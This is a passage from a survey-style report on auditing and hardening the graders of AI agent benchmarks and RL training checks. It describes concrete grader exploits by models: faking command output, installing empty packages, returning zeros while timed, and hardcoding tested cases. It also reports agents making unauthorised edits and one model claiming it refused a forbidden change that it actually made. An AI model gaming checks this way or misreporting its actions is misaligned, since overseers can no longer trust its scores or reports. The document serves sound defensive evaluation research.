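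Hidden cases stop working once they leak, whereas a grader can generate new inputs for every run, as it can with secret flags.

### The final state, and everything else

When an agent works with email or business software, the results usually end up in a database. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office services, compares the database before and after each run to see, for example, whether an email went to the right person. An agent passes if it reaches the right state by any route, and fails if it only says it sent the email.

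Such a check can still miss most of what an agent did if it reads only a few fields. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied agents in simulated company software. In one task, an agent must not go ahead with a system change until a review board approves it. The task's check reads whether a related incident was reopened and whether the status of the change has moved. Three models made unauthorised edits in 20 runs. In 18 of these, they altered descriptions, plans or notes but left the status alone. The check passed all 18, while Khurdi's comparison of the whole database caught them. An unwanted note is, however, less serious than going ahead with an unapproved change.

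Grading by the agent's messages would have been even worse. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. The other models usually made the change openly.

One run is also weak evidence, however good the check is. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on this task in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

Comparing the whole database requires someone to decide which changes are allowed. Some, such as new timestamps, are harmless, and Khurdi's comparison ignores them. Whether others are allowed depends on what the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each of its 201 office tasks a written list of permitted changes. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is not on the list. If the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and there are two with the same subject,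 no changes are permitted until the agent has asked which one.

Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change that wasn't on the list. The ambiguous tasks inflate the second figure because they have no goal to fail, so an agent that guesses counts as both successful and unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The benchmark counts any change that isn't on the list as unauthorised, whether or not it does harm. For example, some users would be glad if an agent that answered a customer also updated the internal ticket.

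Database comparisons can also be tested before anyone relies on them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes injecting known damage into each type of database and confirming that the comparison detected it. This applies the first condition, that the verdict should change when the outcome does. But the study dropped a planned measure of whether agents leaked protected records in their output. A comparison of database states can't detect such a leak, because reading a record doesn't change it.

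Replies to users need a separate check. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a stored correct version in all 507 business tasks, and rejects duplicates and changes to unrelated records. In 30 of the tasks, it also grades the agent's reply with a rubric, and the agent must pass both checks.

For robots, the physical state is the equivalent of the database. SimAudit's repairs moved the checks closer to that state by having them read contact forces instead of commands.

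### Testing what a user would notice

A test that imports a function by name can reject a correct fix, as happened with Pylint's `get_annotation`. One remedy is to test a program only through its public interface, such as its web pages, commands or file formats, so its internal design doesn't affect the result.

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties its checks to the outcome for 200 web applications, each with a real bug. In Focalboard, a project-planning tool, a board that one user shared with another never appeared in the second user's sidebar. To grade a repair, a language model without access to the code opens the application in a browser and follows written steps. It shares a board, logs in as the second user and looks for the board in the sidebar. A second test checks that nearby features still work.

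The researchers tried this grader on the original buggy versions and on the developers' fixes. A perfect grader would find the bug in every buggy version and in none of the fixes, and would find the nearby features working in both. All three versions of the grader came within one percentage point of this, and the cheapest cost 16 cents per task. That is very good for a language-model judge, probably because the question is concrete. But in these trials the bug was either fully present or properly fixed, and a partial repair may be harder to judge. An agent could also fix only the sequence of clicks that the test covers.

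Ordinary use doesn't reveal everything that matters about a program. A security hole may have no visible effect until somebody attacks it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, therefore test repairs from both sides. Suppose a flaw in a file server lets an attacker read private files. An agent could block the attack by disabling all downloads, which would also make the server useless. A repair earns

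R = S × F

where S is 1 if the attacks fail and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the original functions still work and 0 otherwise. Disabling downloads gives S = 1 and F = 0, so it earns nothing.

Getting these tests right took several rounds of review. Language models checked repairs by reading the code and running it, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed with the tests. The researchers then added attacks to catch incomplete repairs, and replaced tests that assumed a particular design with tests of behaviour. S still covers only the attacks that somebody wrote, and a real attacker might find another.

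### A cheap check first

Thorough checks often take too many resources to run on millions of training attempts, so a developer can run a simple check on every attempt and a thorough one on some of those that pass. Because the second check can only overturn passes, it is better suited to stopping exploits than TinyV, which reviews rejections.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which passing answers to review. In their main experiment, a small model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem. If an answer included its own testing function, a quick check ran that function instead of the real tests. At the start, about a quarter of the answers passed this way without solving the problem. The full set of real tests could catch them, but the researchers limited its use to about a third of the passing answers. They penalized each exploit they caught.

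| Which passing answers got the full check | Share of exploits in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers, at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers to randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | near zero |

Reviewing at random hardly helped, but reviewing the problems with the fewest passes almost eliminated exploits within about ten steps in all three repetitions. This is because group-relative training gives a single passing answer among 16 an advantage of 3.75, but if 12 pass, each gets only 0.56. An exploit that is the only answer to pass is therefore reinforced most strongly, so catching it helps most.

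The size of the penalty also mattered. In this experiment, a pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught exploit −2.5. When the researchers gave caught exploits 0.5, the same as a failure, reviewing the eight problems with the fewest passes left exploits at 46%. If every pass in a group is an exploit and all of them drop to 0.5, every answer in the group has the same score and the model learns nothing from that group. Unreviewed exploits still earn the full reward.

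The review budget also had a minimum. With the full penalty, reviewing a fifth of the passes was enough, but reviewing a tenth left exploits at 40% or more.

These results come from two programming environments and models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, in runs of only 40 steps. The full check was also reliable and required few enough resources that the researchers could have run it on everything. A better check with flaws of its own could still train a model to exploit them, as the judge that accepted a single brace did.

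Developers already use layers like this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a language model examined every submission that passed the tests, and those it judged to be exploits earned zero. If ordinary failures also earn zero, this is the weaker kind of penalty. When Li and colleagues reviewed every pass and scored caught exploits as failures, exploits fell to between 1% and 21% by the end of training, depending on the run, whereas they disappeared with the stronger penalty.

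### Goals that resist all of these

None of these methods works well for judging whether an essay is well written. The grader has no reference program to compare the essay with and no database that records whether it was any good. The verdict also has to depend on wording, because wording is a large part of what the reader cares about, and swapping one word for a near-synonym can improve or ruin a sentence.

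Programs can check parts of a research paper, such as whether its code runs and its numbers can be reproduced. But it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking or the result will hold up. A grader that must decide sooner has to rely on signs of quality, such as a confident conclusion or a thorough list of related work, and a model can learn to produce those.

Tests like Ludwick and Hsiao's can still catch a judge of writing that reacts to the wrong things, but they can't show that it has good taste. Even for factual faithfulness, a simpler quality, the researchers relied on people to validate the method. They ranked 11 judge models by their results on the automatic tests, and this ranking agreed fairly closely with one based on human labels, with a correlation of 0.85.

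Human judgment therefore remains the standard for such goals, although it is expensive and sometimes inconsistent. In their survey of robot graders, Wan and colleagues found that human verdicts can apply to any task and come closest to what the designer intended, while cheaper graders are generally less trustworthy. Developers often use human ratings to train a cheaper grader, which then scores far more work than people could read. How much accuracy this loses depends on how much the new work differs from the examples people rated, and a model in training keeps producing new kinds of work.

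## How are existing graders audited and repaired, and at what cost?

Replacing every faulty grader would be slow, so maintainers usually audit the graders they have and patch the faults. Language models now do much of this work for a dollar or two per task. But many of their repairs fail, and a careless repair can make a grader reject legitimate solutions.

### Attack, repair, check

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe a loop of three agents:

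1. A *hacker* gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* studies the exploit and edits a copy of the grader to reject it.
3. A *solver* then does the task honestly. If the edited grader accepts the solver's work, the edit stays. If not, the software undoes the edit and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker then attacks the repaired grader. The loop ends when all three attempts fail or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's code, which a model taking the benchmark normally can't. This access helps a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might exploit later.

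The hacker's step alone can also serve as an audit. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections, without access to the graders' code. The models found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). A language model decided which passes were exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 49 tasks they checked by hand.

One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The grader ran a command that lists the available sizes, so one exploit replaced that command with a script that printed the three expected lines. Another exploit installed empty packages with the right names.

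The 16% figure is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same audit, with the same 3,632 successful exploit runs, but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as hackable. The two papers may have merged overlapping collections differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, they count 13 and 47 hackable tasks out of 89.

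### From 69.9% to 12.1%

Zeng and colleagues added a step before the attack-and-repair loop. When the agent finishes, their software copies only the expected output files to a separate sandbox and grades them there, so the agent can't alter the grader. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then ran up to 15 rounds of the loop. The researchers tested the results with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

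| State of the graders | Opus 5's attacks that succeed, code hidden | Attacks that succeed, code visible | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

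With the code hidden, the success rate fell by 57.8 percentage points. The separate sandbox accounts for 39.8 points of that drop, the first two rounds for 11.8, and the other 13 rounds for only 6.2.

The sandbox barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader's code, because it stops an agent from tampering with the grader but not from producing whatever sign the grader checks for. Later rounds helped more, but this attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The 12.1% figure is therefore a good result only while the grader's code stays secret.

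One run on KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics processors, shows why repeated rounds help. The hacker's program gave correct results when the grader checked them, then returned zeros while the grader measured its speed. The fixer added a check on every timed result. The hacker's next program calculated the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run, and the next three attacks failed.

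BenchJack, the automated exploit finder, also has a repair loop. Wang and colleagues first tried a single round of patches. These stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit because their agents and graders shared an environment, which patching the code didn't change.

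On four benchmarks with better separation, three rounds brought the hackable share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, but this means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The loop Wang and colleagues describe also has no solver, so a grader that rejected everything would appear fully repaired.

### Repairs that reject honest work

That failure occurred on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved computing by running a stored reference solution instead of a solver. The reference didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, which the task instructions showed as the usual method, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The final grader stopped every attack in the test but also rejected every honest attempt. After the fixer relaxed two of its defences, the grader accepted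 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and still stopped the attacks.

On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts accepted fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model served as the solver. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared an intermediate calculation with the reference and so rejected valid solutions that used a different formula. Some of the attempts no longer accepted may have been wrong answers that the original grader had let through.

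In the later study, Opus 5's honest success rate fell by only about two points when Zeng and colleagues had a model review each patch, reran stored honest solutions, and then had a new solver start from scratch. Without these checks, the rate fell to 71.2%. The new solver was useful because a few stored solutions can't represent every honest way to do a task. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed the repaired grader, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that the grader no longer copied.

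Rajan tested repairs to SWE-bench Verified and found that most of the tests a model had written were faulty. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One required Django's `escape` function to decode HTML characters, when it is meant to encode them.

A language-model judge didn't reliably catch such mistakes. In a run with no check against the gold patch, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but Rajan ran the new tests and found that only one had been.

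Rajan's rule is to keep a new test only if it passes on the gold patch and fails on the exploit. Both conditions matter. In the runs that checked only the gold patch, 42 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit could be checked by running the test. In 16 of these, the test passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so it did not block the exploit.

Rajan later applied the full rule to the SWE-smith training data, where a wider search had found 324 fixes that models judged to be wrong. Models wrote a qualifying test for 290 of them (90%), and no test met both conditions for the other 34.

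The rule compares only two programs, so a test that copied pytest's 42-character limit from the gold patch could meet both conditions and still reject another correct fix. Rerunning several honest solutions, as Zeng and colleagues did, helps catch such tests.

### Finding faults without an attacker

An attacker looks for easy ways to pass, so it won't find tests that reject good work, and it can miss cases where a grader accepts bad work. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, although none of Rajan's attacks had got past them. One checked only the row count and minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the minimum were missing.

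*Veritas* (2026) reports similar gaps. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the tests gave full marks to a gold patch with one block of changes removed. Some of those blocks may not have mattered to the task. In another benchmark, a grader scored lists of genes but ignored any that weren't on the correct list, so wrong additions did not lower the score.

Other audits compare a task's instruction with its grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that its creators later confirmed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, but that alone doesn't show the tasks were faulty, since removing any hard tasks would also raise the average.

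Terminal-Bench's maintainers combined an audit with user reports and runs of the reference solutions. This led them to repair 28 of 89 tasks and release version 2.1 (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). In 57% of the repaired tasks, the grader didn't match the instruction. In 43%, something the task relied on, such as a software package or website, had changed since the task was released. The repairs moved scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places.

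The automated audit caught 20 of the 28 tasks that were eventually repaired (71.4%). It also raised 15 false alarms, so 57.1% of its warnings were right. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because it helped choose the repairs. The audit is accurate enough to decide which tasks people should check first, but not to change tasks automatically.

### 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI first recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, then judged about 30% of it to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes how researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

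After two earlier rounds of repairs, auditors looked for remaining faults in two ways. A model compared each instruction with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the warnings, which left 161 suspect tasks. Four agent setups also attempted every task, and a model classified each failure as caused by the agent or by the task. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the comparison had missed. Some faults became apparent only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

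Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. If the tests required something the instruction hadn't mentioned, the engineers added it to the instruction. If the tests themselves were faulty, they usually removed the task, and they never changed a test to match an instruction.

One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the tests required "Sample", but agents following the instruction returned "Sample.app". After the engineers added the missing rule to the instruction, five systems solved the task, which no earlier setup had solved.

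To check each edited instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from it without seeing the original task or the gold patch. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This checks that the instruction is sufficient, but not whether the tests would catch a wrong solution.

After a final review of the whole set, the maintainers had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the original benchmark. The revised benchmark has 642 tasks. The maintainers also blocked internet access while the agents worked and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

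Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to exploit 100 of the 642 tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. The model found exploits for 23. In one, a program that should have rewritten database queries contained a table of the 16 tested queries. In another, a security option rejected only the two arguments that the tests used. For 35 more tasks, a patch passed the tests but Rajan couldn't confirm whether it was right. Given the sample size, the hackable share of the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

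After 404 hours of work, nearly a quarter of the tasks were still hackable. Nobody ran the same attack on the original benchmark, so we can't tell how much the repairs reduced that share. Most of the work also addressed a different problem, since 403 of the 480 tasks mainly had faults that make correct solutions fail. Only 34 mainly had weak tests. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they removed 33 of those tasks and strengthened one.

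Fixing the remaining false rejects would barely change the strongest systems' scores. Claude Opus 5 fails only 4 of the 642 tasks, so its score could rise by at most 0.6 points. False accepts could matter more, because nobody has measured how many of its 638 passes are wrong. Further work on this benchmark should therefore focus on stronger tests. Rajan has already produced one for each of the 23 hackable tasks.

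### What the work costs

| Work | Tasks | Money | People's time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* | 50 | Under $15 | Experts review the findings | Five models |
| Rajan's attacks and checks on SWE-bench Verified | 49 | $14.36 | 20 patches read by hand | A few hours in test containers |
| Zeng and colleagues, single repair | 105 | $25.41 | None in the loop | Ordinary servers |
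| Zeng and colleagues, repeated repair on Terminal-Bench | 105 | $152.59 | None in the loop | Ordinary servers |
| Zeng and colleagues, repeated repair on KernelBench | 53 | $234.49 | None in the loop | 16 graphics processors |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 731 | Engineers' pay | 404 hours | Four agent runs per task |

The dollar amounts are model usage fees, and those from Zeng and colleagues leave out some judging and review calls. Repeated repair on Terminal-Bench cost about $1.45 per task, and attacks with the code hidden then succeeded 12.1% of the time. A single repair that went through the same checks cost about $0.24 per task, and these attacks then succeeded 24.5% of the time.

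At an assumed $100 an hour, the engineers' time would have cost about $40,000, or $84 for each task they repaired or removed. Their work was harder than what the automatic loops did, because they had to decide what each task should require.

Automated audits are also cheap compared with running a benchmark, so an organisation with the budget to test a few models can afford to attack the grader first. An average attempt at a SWE-Bench Pro V2 task in Claude Code cost $2.90, so one run through all 642 tasks costs about $1,900.

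### What a benchmark should publish

Two checklists cover much of what designers should examine before releasing a benchmark. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, focuses on task validity and outcome validity. The Agent-Eval Checklist, by Wang and colleagues, has 30 yes-or-no questions, most of them about security. Some concern the signal a grader checks. The checklist advises designers to avoid substring matching on short answers, try inputs that should not match, and keep crashed tasks in the total.

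It also recommends running an agent that gives empty responses and treating any task on which the agent scores above zero as faulty. That test would have exposed the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. But none of the 30 questions requires a measured error rate, so a benchmark could satisfy them all and still leave readers unsure how far to trust its scores.

A published score should come with three further pieces of information.

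Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered grader releases with a public record of every change. A grader's settings, such as its time limit, can also affect scores. When the researchers extended the limit on Terminal-Bench, most of a 20-point gap between two agent programs running the same model, GPT-5.4, disappeared. Anyone comparing those programs needs to know which limit was used.

A useful audit measures how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, using the tested model's own outputs. Error rates from another model may not apply, and an average can hide large differences between problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

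To estimate the rates, people can label a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. Suppose a grader passes 60% of a model's outputs, 10% of the sampled passes are wrong, and 5% of the sampled failures are right. The true success rate is then about

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

Wrong outputs that pass the grader make up 6% of all outputs, and 44% of all outputs are wrong, so the false-accept rate is 6/44, or about 14%. Correct outputs that fail make up 2% of all outputs, and 56% are correct, so the false-reject rate is 2/56, or about 4%. An audit that labels only the passing outputs would miss the false rejects.

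A benchmark should name the model used to attack its grader in an audit and report what the model had access to, how many attempts it had, and how much the results varied between runs. Without these details, a claim that the grader resisted attack means little. The hackable share Rajan reported for the same SWE-bench tests more than doubled with a stronger attacker.

Publishing the grader's code helps other people find faults, but it also helps attackers. Opus 5 succeeded about five times as often on the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks when it could read the code. Generating new test inputs for each run reduces that risk.
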